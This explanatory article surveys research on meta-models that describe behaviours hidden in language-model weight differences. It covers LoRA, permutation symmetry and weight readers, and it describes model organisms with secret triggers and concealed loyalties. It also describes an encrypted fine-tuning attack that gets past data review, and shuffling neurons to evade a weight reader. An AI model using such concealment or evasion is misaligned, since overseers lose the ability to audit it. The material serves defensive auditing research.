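# Trained meta-models that describe behaviours encoded in weight differences

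## Weight differences and two ways to read them

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that sit mostly in large matrices. Developers seldom train one from nothing for each new purpose. They start from an existing model, the base model, and fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning may give a model a new tone or new facts. It may also give it habits that nobody intended, or that somebody intended and kept quiet about. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups trained meta-models that turn the change in the weights into a description, in ordinary language, of what the change does. (A meta-model is a model trained on many other models, or on their weights, to predict or describe their properties.)

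The change itself is simple to write down. If W is one weight matrix of the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then

W′ = W + ΔW

and ΔW is the weight difference, or weight diff, for that matrix. The weight difference of the whole model is the collection of these over all its matrices.

A person cannot look at several billion such numbers and work out what the fine-tuned model will do, even though they encode its behaviour. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the difference a "task vector" and showed that one can do arithmetic with it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic internet comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.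 Adding a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8%, so the effect came from that particular difference and not from disturbing the weights in general. The experimenters knew what their vector encoded because they had chosen the training data, but someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger has the vector without knowing what it encodes.

### LoRA and rank

In full-parameter fine-tuning every weight may change, so the difference contains as many numbers as the model, and each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, that came to 350 gigabytes a copy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

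W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where the rank r is a small number the developer picks. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant, which one can fold into B.) Together, B and A make up a LoRA adapter, which users can store and share as a small, separate file.

Full-parameter fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4096 × 4096 matrix. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 4096 × 16 numbers in each of B and A, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) gives the general counts for an m × n matrix and a rank-r adapter as mn for full fine-tuning and mr + rn for LoRA.

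The product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so a LoRA adapter can change every weight in W, but not independently. A maps the input vector from 4096 numbers to 16, and B maps those 16 to 4096 outputs. The update therefore depends on at most 16 independent directions in the input and changes the output along at most 16. A rank-1 adapter has one input direction and one output direction.

For many behaviours, a low-rank adapter seems to be enough. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports experiments in which LoRA matched full-parameter fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did so even at rank 1. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the adapter could hold. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, contains about 3 million numbers.

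However, models that perform equally well can still have different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared fine-tuned matrices with the originals by singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions ranked by strength. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA at ranks up to at least 256 produced "intruder dimensions", their name for strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix. Full-parameter fine-tuning almost never produced them. LoRA at rank 2048 also produced none in a model tuned on mathematics. These results are a reason for caution when training a meta-model only on LoRA updates, because a full-parameter difference may have a structure that the training data lacked.

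Researchers have relied on LoRA anyway, probably mainly because it saves storage. A meta-model needs thousands of fine-tuned models to learn from. For one experiment in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 of them, all at rank 1. Full copies of an eight-billion-weight model in that quantity, at two bytes per weight, would take up about 76 terabytes.

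### Why read the difference

Training data is the obvious place to look for what fine-tuning did, but it is often unavailable. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and reports that 7.1% declared their training datasets in the metadata and only 29.6% named a base model. Both figures are rough, because a model's documentation may mention data that its metadata leaves out, and some models have no base model to name. When the base model is unknown, the weight difference can't be computed either, because that requires subtracting W. Large developers can't be relied on to disclose their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them out of 100, lists training data among the topics on which they are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, although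 the index also added indicators and companies in that time.

Even when the training data is available, it may be too large for anyone to read, or reading it may not reveal what the model learned. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) reproduced a known attack on commercial fine-tuning services that trains a model first on harmless examples and then on encrypted ones. A reviewer could read every example and find nothing objectionable, but the resulting models answer harmful requests written in cipher while behaving normally on plain text.

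The alternative is to test the model, but this also fails for some fine-tunes. A hidden behaviour is a learned behaviour that appears only under some condition, or that the model does not admit when asked. The trigger is the input condition that switches it on. For example, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, to bring up the NBA, the American basketball league, whenever the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is 432", followed by further digits. If a message with that opening asks whether language models are smart, the model replies about star players and LeBron James. With another code, or none, it replies as any assistant would. A real tester would not know the format, and even one who did would have a thousand three-digit prefixes to try.

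The researchers measured how well such testing works on a hundred of these models, each with its own topic and trigger code. A second language model guessed each topic from the model's replies, and the guesses were scored on a five-point scale. They scored 1.21 when the model was asked directly what topic it was trained on, and 1.38 when it was asked twenty ordinary questions. When the researchers put the trigger in front of the twenty questions, the guesses became about as good as those of their own weight-based method, so the questions without the trigger had missed a behaviour that the models did have.

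A model can also conceal a behaviour without a secret code. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models further not to admit it. A language model investigating them through only a chat interface, with ten guesses per attempt, named the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best prompting tool raised this to 58.0%. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, came out in ordinary conversation. The case for reading weights is therefore weakest for behaviours that show in a model's everyday answers, and much stronger for those behind a trigger that no tester would think of.

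### The WeightDiffQA task

Goel and colleagues formalised this aim as a task called WeightDiffQA. Given a language model M, a fine-tuned version M′, and a natural-language question q about the differences between them, a method must answer q in natural language. The question can be anything from "What topic have you been trained on?" to whether M′ has a backdoor. The task gets harder as the difference between the models grows. If M had random weights and M′ were the same network after all of its training, the question would be about everything the model had learned.

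Researchers can check answers to WeightDiffQA because they can choose the correct answer in advance. This is often impossible in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where there is no known correct account of what a component does. For example, if the answer is to be "Harry Potter", the experimenter instructs an ordinary language model to talk like a Harry Potter fan, collects its replies to many prompts, and fine-tunes M on them. This produces a new model, M′, whose difference from M has a known description. WeightDiffQA is the inverse problem of recovering the description from the two models. Because making such pairs is easy, researchers can make thousands of them for both training and testing.

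A model organism is a model that someone has trained to have a known behaviour in order to check descriptions of it. The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice because they are convenient. The basketball model and the 56 models of *AuditBench* are model organisms.

But the answer key is accurate only if fine-tuning instilled exactly what the experimenters intended. It may instil less. Goel and colleagues noticed that their models tended to under-react to the trigger, so a single question with the code attached often revealed only part of the topic. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for this by testing each model in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and every model displayed the behaviour more strongly than the model it was fine-tuned from. Fine-tuning may also instil behaviours that nobody wrote down, which are harder to detect. A meta-model that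 correctly reported one of these would be penalised for it.

Goel and colleagues studied only weight differences simple enough to summarise by answering one fixed question. They note that fine-tuning in practice often changes many behaviours at once, and they present their results as a proof of concept.

### Weight readers and self-describing adapters

Researchers have approached the problem in two ways. One is to build a weight reader, a separate meta-model that takes weights as input, much as an image classifier takes pixels. It need not run the fine-tuned model. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) presents a reader that uses only the LoRA file, without running the base model or consulting the training data. It outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the adapter. A simple classifier can use this embedding to predict, for example, which emotions featured in the training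 text. WeightDiffQA requires answers in words, which this reader does not produce. The readers in *LoRAcles* are language models that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them in sentences.

The other approach is a self-describing adapter. This is a single LoRA adapter, trained across many fine-tuned models, that makes each of them state what its fine-tuning changed. The user attaches it to the fine-tuned model, which then runs and answers a question about itself. While it answers, each of the matrices involved holds

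W + ΔW + B*A*

where ΔW is the difference under study and B*A* is the self-describing adapter's own update. From one fine-tuned model to the next ΔW varies and B*A* stays the same. It follows that the adapter cannot simply store the right answer. Whatever distinguishes a correct report on one model from a correct report on another has to come from ΔW, by way of its effect on the computation. (The adapter can still store a good guess at what fine-tuned models are usually like, which is one way to get a fluent and false report.) Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method of Goel and colleagues, trains adapters of this sort, and Shenoy and colleagues extended it to larger models and more varied behaviours.

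A weight reader can process a large collection of adapter files without loading and questioning each fine-tuned model. Because the fine-tuned model does not produce the answer, any training it has had against admitting its behaviour cannot directly affect the answer. However, a weight reader has to learn what patterns in weight matrices mean. A self-describing adapter has less of this to learn, because the network already uses ΔW whenever it computes an output. Goel and colleagues give this as their main reason for expecting self-describing adapters to work.

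The drawback is that the answer comes from the model being examined, with its fine-tuning still active. Goel and colleagues point out that the adapter could interfere with the weight difference it is supposed to describe, and that the original model is not available for comparison while the answer is generated. They also leave open whether their adapters mainly interpret the weights or the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes as it runs.

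Systems of both types that answer in words have so far each depended on a particular base model. Self-describing adapters learn from fine-tunes of one base model and attach to fine-tunes of that model. Among weight readers, one *LoRAcle* is built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, and according to its model card, weight encodings from other base models will not transfer to it.

### Held-out and out-of-distribution tests

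A score for any of these systems is hard to interpret without knowing how much the test models differed from the training models. A held-out behaviour is one that the experimenters left out of the meta-model's training but drew from the same categories as the training behaviours. Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660 of their 4,760 topic models and tested on the remaining 100. The test topics were new, but the type of trigger, the rank and the fine-tuning recipe had all appeared in training.

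An out-of-distribution test uses models that differ in kind from the training examples. In one such test, the same researchers replaced the SEP code with a zero-width space, an invisible character. In another, they kept the behaviour but changed the fine-tuning method, applying an adapter trained on rank-1 updates to models made by full-parameter fine-tuning.

The test cases differ in how new they were to the adapters. A model with an invisible trigger still has one favourite topic, as every model in the training set did, and the adapter still has to answer the one question it was trained on. The cipher models of Shenoy and colleagues are much less like the training data, because the training set for the adapter tested on them contained no encrypted text and no models trained to stop refusing harmful requests.

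## Networks that process weights and respect the reordering of neurons

Very different weight matrices can produce exactly the same behaviour, which is a problem for any weight reader. The simplest reason is that the neurons inside a network have no natural order. Much of the early research on networks that process weights, most of it on small image models, focused on handling this lack of order. Neuron order matters less for weight differences than for separately trained networks.

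### Swapping two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer of two neurons, and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero (an operation called ReLU). The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden values. Let the weights be

W₁ = [1, 2; 3, −1]  and  W₂ = [2, 1]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and each column of W₂ holds that neuron's outgoing weight. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons compute 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 − 1 = 2, and the output is 2×3 + 1×2 = 8.

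Now swap the two hidden neurons:

W₁ = [3, −1; 1, 2]  and  W₂ = [1, 2]

Every entry in both matrices has changed. The hidden values are now 2 and 3, and the output is 1×2 + 2×3 = 8, as before. For the input (1, −1), the weighted sums are −1 and 4, ReLU turns them into 0 and 4, and the output is 4 with either set of weights. The two networks give the same output for every input because they add the same terms in a different order. The rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ must be swapped together. Swapping only the rows would give 2×2 + 1×3 = 7 for the first input.

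For any permutation matrix P (a matrix that only reorders), replacing W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves the function unchanged. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so reordering before it gives the same result as reordering after it. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2023) traces the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. A common test network in this literature has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and only 1,185 weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its sum). This network has about 7 × 10⁷⁰ orderings, all of which compute the same function.

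### Flattened weights and the first weight readers

The most obvious weight reader is an ordinary fully connected network that takes all the weights as one long vector. It has a separate coefficient for every position in the vector, so when the 3 in the example above moves from the third position to the first, a different coefficient multiplies it. Nothing in the architecture makes the output the same for both orderings, so the reader has to learn this from examples. Researchers can add reordered copies to the training data, but only a tiny fraction of the 10⁷⁰ possible ones.

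The first networks that read weights mostly worked around the reordering of neurons. In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues predicted the accuracy of image classifiers from their weights, and Eilertsen and colleagues predicted the settings used to train a network. Both groups applied standard networks to either flattened weights or summary statistics. A statistic such as the average weight in a layer does not depend on the order of the neurons, but it discards most of the information in the weights. Schürholt and colleagues (2021) used self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, to turn whole networks into embeddings. They used a transformer that compared the rows of the weight matrices with one another, and neuron reordering motivated how they augmented its training data. Langosco and colleagues later trained meta-models to detect backdoors, which are deliberately planted hidden behaviours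 that a trigger activates. This is closer to describing behaviours encoded in weight differences, but the meta-models only give a yes-or-no answer.

Navon and colleagues measured how much the ordering problem reduces accuracy. Their test networks were implicit neural representations, small networks that each store one image by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its brightness. Each network started from its own random seed. The meta-model had to classify the stored image from the weights alone, as one of ten handwritten digits (MNIST) or one of ten types of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

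| Reader | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network on flattened weights | 17.55% | 19.91% |
| The same, with reordered copies added in training | 29.26% | 22.76% |
| The same, after aligning the neurons | 58.98% | 47.79% |
| Transformer design of Schürholt and colleagues | 26.57% | 26.97% |
| DWSNets, the design of Navon and colleagues | 85.71% | 67.06% |

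The aligned version used an algorithm that reorders each network's neurons to match those of the others. Finding the best match is hard, so the alignment was only approximate, but it still more than tripled the plain reader's accuracy on digits. Adding reordered copies helped much less. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, ran a similar comparison and found that the plain readers fit even their training data poorly, especially when it included reordered copies. A shortage of examples therefore seems not to have been their only problem.

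### A layer that respects reordering

The alternative is to build the symmetry into the reader. A function of a matrix is equivariant if reordering the rows and columns of the input reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else, and invariant if it leaves the output unchanged. A reader that answers a question about a network should be invariant, and one can build it from equivariant layers followed by a sum.

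The simplest equivariant layer is linear and acts on a single matrix X. Without the equivariance restriction, each entry of the output Y could depend on each entry of X through its own coefficient, which gives 16 coefficients for a 2 × 2 matrix and 100 million for a 100 × 100 matrix.

Equivariance forces most of these coefficients to be equal. Consider the coefficient that links the top-left entry of X to the top-right entry of Y, and the one that links the bottom-left entry of X to the bottom-right entry of Y. Swapping the two rows turns the first link into the second. If the layer is to give the same result apart from the swap, the two coefficients must be the same number. The argument applies to any two links that reordering can carry onto each other. All that reordering preserves about a link is whether its two ends share a row and whether they share a column, which leaves four cases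 and four free coefficients:

- w₁ where the ends share both row and column
- w₂ where they share only the row
- w₃ where they share only the column
- w₄ where they share neither

It is easier to compute the layer from sums. Write Rᵢ for the sum of row i, Cⱼ for the sum of column j, and T for the total. The entries that share only the row with position (i, j) add up to Rᵢ − Xᵢⱼ, those that share only the column to Cⱼ − Xᵢⱼ, and those that share neither to T − Rᵢ − Cⱼ + Xᵢⱼ. Collecting terms gives

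Yᵢⱼ = a Xᵢⱼ + b Rᵢ + c Cⱼ + d T

with a = w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄, b = w₂ − w₄, c = w₃ − w₄ and d = w₄. Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets*, proved that, apart from an added constant, no other linear form has the property. They were working on tables of film ratings, in which the order of the users and of the films is equally arbitrary.

For a check, take X = [1, 2; 3, −1], the first weight matrix from the example, with a = 2, b = 1, c = −1 and d = 1. The row sums are 3 and 2, the column sums are 4 and 1, and the total is 5. The top-left output is 2×1 + 3 − 4 + 5 = 6, and the full result is

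Y = [6, 11; 9, 4]

Swapping the rows of X gives [3, −1; 1, 2]. The row sums swap, the column sums and the total stay the same, and the layer outputs [9, 4; 6, 11], which is Y with its rows swapped. The outputs sum to 30 in both cases, so a reader that ends by summing them is invariant to the swap. A layer that doubled only the top-left entry would fail this test, because it would double the 1 before the swap and the 3 after it.

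A layer with only four coefficients can't express much, so practical layers store a list of numbers (channels) at each position of the matrix. Each coefficient then becomes a small matrix that mixes the channels. The network stacks several of these layers with a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. This function preserves equivariance because it acts on each entry separately.

### From one matrix to a whole network

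The single-matrix layer allows the rows and columns of each matrix to move freely. In a real network they are tied, since the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next belong to the same neurons. This gives the layer more information to use. If entry (j, k) of Wᵢ is the weight from neuron k to neuron j, the layer of Zhou and colleagues computes

new Wᵢ[j, k] = a·Wᵢ[j, k] + b·(row j of Wᵢ) + c·(column k of Wᵢ) + e·(row k of Wᵢ₋₁) + f·(column j of Wᵢ₊₁) + Σₛ dₛ·(total of Wₛ)

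where each bracket stands for a sum and every matrix Wᵢ has its own set of coefficients. The term with e brings in everything that enters neuron k, the term with f everything that leaves neuron j, and the last term a total from each matrix in the network.

This version also assumes that the input and output neurons are interchangeable, which is usually false. For example, exchanging the outputs for "cat" and "dog" changes what a classifier does. Zhou and colleagues handle this by adding position labels to the first and last matrices. They also derive a stricter layer that respects only the reordering of hidden neurons. It is mathematically equivalent to the layer in DWSNets, which Navon and colleagues had published shortly before. The stricter layer gives each input and output neuron its own coefficients, so its size grows with the square of their number. This can make the layer too large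 to use for classifiers with tens of thousands of outputs, and a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

The gain over cruder methods depends on what is being predicted. On a collection of small image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues ranked networks by predicted accuracy and scored the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. The stricter design scored 0.934, while the older approach of Unterthiner and colleagues, based on statistics, scored 0.915. The gap was wider on a second collection, trained on photographs of house numbers. Coarse statistics apparently reflect an overall property like accuracy, but it would be risky to assume that they also reflect a narrow hidden behaviour.

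A third family of designs represents the network as a graph. Lim and colleagues (*Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, 2023) and Kofinas and colleagues (2024) make each neuron a node and each weight an edge, with biases stored at the nodes. A graph neural network then updates the nodes in rounds. In each round, every node receives a message from each neighbour, computed from the neighbour's current values and the weight on the connecting edge, and uses the sum of these messages to update its own values. Because all the nodes share the same small functions and a sum doesn't depend on order, reordering the hidden neurons cannot affect the graph network's output. Extra labels mark the input and output neurons, which have fixed roles. The main practical advantage is that one graph network can process networks of different shapes, whereas a DWSNet fits a single architecture.

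These networks use an edge for every weight, so processing large models takes a lot of computation. According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026), the largest model processed with an earlier design of these kinds was a Llama-style transformer with about 111 million weights. That required keeping only 5% of the edges, and each prediction still took more than ten seconds. The eight-billion-weight models used in work on weight differences are about seventy times larger. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues reduce the computation by merging the nodes of each layer, attention head or block into one after a few rounds, and they process image models of up to 86 million weights. Their tests include detecting backdoors in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

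### How much the designs can express

Building in a symmetry restricts what a reader can compute and might exclude something useful. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) studied how much this limits readers of multilayer perceptrons, the plain fully connected networks in the examples above. They proved that DWSNets, both versions of neural functionals, and the two graph designs can approximate exactly the same functions, by showing how the layers of each design can imitate those of another. The neural functional transformer, a later design based on attention, matches the others only when no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases.

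These designs can approximate certain kinds of continuous target as closely as one likes, a property called universality. This holds without conditions when the target is a property of the function that a network computes, such as its accuracy. How strongly a network reacts to a trigger is one such property, so the theory gives no reason to think that respecting the reordering of neurons would stop these designs from detecting it.

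Other properties depend on the weights themselves, such as the sum of their squares, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Universality can fail for these properties. Dayan and colleagues constructed two networks with weights of only 0 and 1 for which every reader in the class gives the same output, although their second weight matrices have different ranks. Universality holds if all the biases within each hidden layer are distinct, because sorting by bias then puts every network's neurons in a standard order, which lets the reader do whatever a reader of flattened weights could do. Ties between biases are unlikely in ordinary trained networks but common when the weights are stored at very low precision.

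The third kind of target takes one network and outputs another, for example a version that stores the same image with thicker strokes. If the output must have the same architecture as the input, some targets cannot be achieved because a network of fixed size can represent only functions of limited complexity, and the edited function may exceed that limit. A large enough architecture removes this obstacle, again provided that the biases are distinct.

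Dayan and colleagues applied this last result by having the reader output eight networks and averaging those networks' outputs. On the benchmark for thickening MNIST digits, a graph metanetwork with this change had a mean squared error of 0.0106, against 0.0160 for the best earlier method, which is the 34% improvement they report. The improvement comes from giving an editing network a larger output, so it is not evidence that anyone can now extract more information from weights.

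Networks with equal expressive power can also perform differently after training. DWSNets and the stricter neural functionals have equivalent layers, but on the MNIST networks DWSNets have a published accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 79.11% for the neural functionals. On Fashion-MNIST the neural functionals do better, with 68.94% compared with 67.06%. Dayan and colleagues leave training and generalisation to future work, though these are arguably the harder questions for a meta-model that has to describe unfamiliar behaviours.

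### Mixed architectures

Reordering neurons is more complicated in modern networks because many layers can share one order. A transformer repeatedly adds the output of a block to a running vector, the residual stream. Addition matches the two vectors entry by entry, so every block that reads from the stream or writes to it must use the same order. Until recently, researchers worked out these constraints by hand for each architecture and sometimes made mistakes. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, point out that the graph of Kofinas and colleagues allows some reorderings of attention weights that change the network's function and excludes others that preserve it.

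Kozyra and Bronstein's solution is a program that traces a model's code and automatically works out which positions must be reordered together. Each such group is an "interface", and the operations that connect interfaces, such as multiplication by a weight matrix, are "modules". In a typical transformer, the whole residual stream is one interface. Each attention head adds two, one for its queries and keys and one for its values, and the feed-forward part of each block adds another. A model with 12 blocks of 12 heads therefore has 1 + 12 × 25 = 301 interfaces, compared with about 84,000 nodes in a graph of neurons. That is few enough for a network processing the weights to compare every pair.

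To test this, they trained 1,200 small vision transformers with 100 different architectures and measured how well readers could predict each one's performance on various classes of images, some of them blurred or noisy. The score was again Kendall's τ, computed among networks of the same architecture so that readers could not score well by using size alone. On architectures absent from training, the new reader scored 0.80 and the best of the older designs scored 0.55. On architectures larger than any in training, the scores were 0.75 and 0.58. When Kozyra and Bronstein removed the comparison between interfaces from a smaller version of the reader, its score on unseen architectures fell from 0.71 to 0.33, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from that comparison.

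These results come from one training run per design, on one family of models and one dataset. The reader also took about three times as long to train as the graph network it was compared with. A more immediate obstacle for language models is that the program does not accept rotary position embeddings, which Llama and Qwen models use to represent word order. Kozyra and Bronstein ran their reader on GPT-2 models of up to 355 million weights, but only to measure memory use, with random weights and invented labels.

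### Why fine-tuned copies mostly share an order

The networks in Navon and colleagues' test all started from different random seeds, so the fifth neuron of one did not correspond to the fifth neuron of another. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually changes the base model's weights only slightly, so the fifth neuron of the fine-tuned model still corresponds to the fifth neuron of the base model. Two fine-tuned copies of the same base model therefore have their neurons in the same order, even if they learned unrelated behaviours.

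Researchers who train networks to generate weights already rely on this. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) note in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* that earlier methods typically avoided the ordering problem by aligning neurons or by learning only from networks with a common origin, including checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

A weight difference makes sense only if the neurons are in the same order in both models. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the top-left entry of W₁ = [1, 2; 3, −1] from 1 to 1.1. The difference is [0.1, 0; 0, 0]. Swapping the fine-tuned model's two neurons before subtracting would instead give [2, −3; −1.9, 3], which is almost entirely an effect of the swap. Ilharco and colleagues' arithmetic with task vectors would not work on such differences.

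For a reader of weight differences, then, a given position means the same thing in every training example, so plain flattening loses its main disadvantage. Treating neurons as interchangeable could even do harm. For example, swapping the rows of the difference [0.1, 0; 0, 0] gives [0, 0; 0.1, 0], so an invariant reader that receives only the difference must give the same answer for both. But adding them to the base model, with W₂ = [2, 1] unchanged, produces different networks, which output 8.2 and 8.1 respectively for the input (1, 1). Neurons in a given base model have different functions, so it matters which of them changed. An equivariant reader can recover this information if it also receives the base weights, which let it distinguish the neurons. Alternatively, a reader tied to one base model can learn what each position does.

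A fine-tuned model isn't guaranteed to share its base model's neuron order. Someone who wanted to defeat a weight reader could shuffle the neurons of a fully fine-tuned model before publishing it, without changing its behaviour. An examiner would then have to undo the shuffle before subtracting the base weights. This should be much easier than aligning independently trained networks, since most neurons would still closely resemble their originals. Shuffling doesn't work on a LoRA adapter by itself, because the adapter has to fit the neuron order of the public base model, although many different pairs of B and A can produce the same update BA.

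## Turning LoRA updates into embeddings

Many pairs of factors B and A have the same product, so any method that reads a LoRA file has to deal with a second ambiguity besides the order of the neurons. Researchers have largely solved this second problem. From an adapter, they can predict its test scores and the subject of its training images well, but the content of its training text much less well.

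### One update, many pairs of factors

Let r be the adapter's rank and G any invertible r × r matrix. Then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

so replacing B by BG and A by G⁻¹A rewrites the file without changing the model. At rank 1, G is just a nonzero number g. Take

B = [1; 2] and A = [3, 4], which give BA = [3, 4; 6, 8]

With g = 2 the factors become [2; 4] and [1.5, 2], and with g = −1 they become [−1; −2] and [−3, −4]. Both pairs multiply to the same matrix as before, and so do infinitely many others, because g can be any number except zero. At rank 16, G has 256 entries that can vary.

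Distances between flattened factors can therefore be badly misleading. Written as one list, the original pair is (1, 2, 3, 4). The list (−1, −2, −3, −4) encodes the same update but is about 11 away from the original, while (−1, −2, 3, 4) encodes the opposite update and is only about 4.5 away.

LoRA training usually starts from random values, so two runs on the same data can end with quite different factors even if their updates are similar.

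### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to multiply the factors and use the product BA as the input, because BA is the same for every G. However, BA is large, with as many entries as the full weight matrix.

Another option is to build the symmetry into the reader, as the designs for neuron order do. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, later published under a title about GL-equivariant metanetworks, worked out what such a network looks like. (GL is the mathematicians' name for the group of invertible matrices.) Each linear layer multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. Since G acts on the other side of each factor, it passes through the layer unchanged:

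(BG, G⁻¹A) becomes (ΦBG, G⁻¹AΨ)

They proved that no other linear layer has this property. Their network, GL-net, uses such layers to shrink the factors, multiplies them so that G cancels, and passes the resulting matrix, about 32 × 32, to an ordinary network.

In the rank-1 example, let Φ = [1, 1] and Ψ = [1; 1]. The original factors give ΦB = 3 and AΨ = 7, with product 21. The pair with g = 2 gives 6 and 3.5, whose product is also 21 because the factors of 2 cancel. In effect, the layer computes Φ(BA)Ψ, a learned compression of the update, without forming the large matrix BA. Putterman and colleagues often found that one linear layer was enough, in which case GL-net amounts to this compression followed by a standard classifier.

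The remaining option is a canonical form, a single representative for all pairs with the same product. Putterman and colleagues tried two partial versions. One rotates each adapter's factors to match those of a template adapter as closely as possible. This removes differences due to rotation but not those due to other choices of G, such as the g = 2 in the example. The other keeps only the singular values of BA, the strengths of its separate directions. These don't depend on G, but they leave out too much. For example, the update [3, 4; 6, 8] and its negative have the same singular value, about 11.2, but push the model in opposite directions.

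To compare the readers, the researchers trained 3,900 adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, each on photographs of one celebrity. They trained another 2,046 on images of different subsets of ten kinds of object, and 2,000 for a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, on science questions from different subsets of 19 sources. The readers had to predict facial attributes, the kinds of object, the text sources, and the language model's score on a science exam. The exam predictions are evaluated by R², the share of the variation in scores that they explain.

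| Input to the reader | Face attributes | Kinds of object | Text sources | Exam score (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 51.6% | 0.107 |
| Factors rotated to a template | 87.2% | 87.8% | 55.0% | 0.965 |
| Singular values only | 77.3% | 65.6% | 55.1% | 0.983 |
| Multiplied-out update | 89.1% | 88.9% | 62.5% | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.987 |

The test adapters were new, but they came from the same three collections as the training adapters. The plain reader learned almost nothing from raw factors. Its 72.4% on faces was identical in every run, so it was probably giving the more common answer each time. The multiplied-out update does nearly as well as GL-net with no allowance for neuron order, which supports the point that fine-tuned copies of one base model already share an order.

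The last two columns matter more for work on hidden behaviours. Singular values alone predict the exam score almost perfectly, even though they contain no information about direction. Training settings varied at random between these adapters, so the strength of an update probably reflects how far its training went, and a reader can predict the score without knowing what the adapter learned. Identifying the text sources requires some of that knowledge, and the best reader was right 62.5% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

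GL-net also scales to large models more easily than graph networks do. It took at most seconds to process each adapter sized for GPT-3, while the model that reads multiplied-out updates ran out of memory on the largest inputs. GL-net can also read adapters of ranks absent from its training data. A version trained only on rank 4 did well on most ranks up to 32, though less well on rank 1.

### W2T step by step

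W2T, a model by Han and colleagues that takes LoRA updates as input, computes a full canonical form of each update without forming the product BA. This form keeps the update's directions as well as their strengths.

It starts with a QR decomposition of each factor. This splits a matrix into Q, whose columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and a small triangular matrix R. Writing B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A gives

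BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The core in the middle, R_B R_Aᵀ, is only r × r. W2T takes the singular value decomposition of this core and multiplies the resulting directions by Q_B and Q_A, which yields the decomposition of the whole update:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The components are ordered from strongest to weakest, and each has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. Finding them without multiplying out the matrix took 0.8 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the multiplied-out matrix.

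In the rank-1 example, B = [1; 2] has length √5 and A = [3, 4] has length 5. The core is the single number 5√5, about 11.2, with u = (0.447, 0.894) and v = (0.6, 0.8). For the pair with g = 2, the lengths are 2√5 and 2.5, but the core, u and v are the same.

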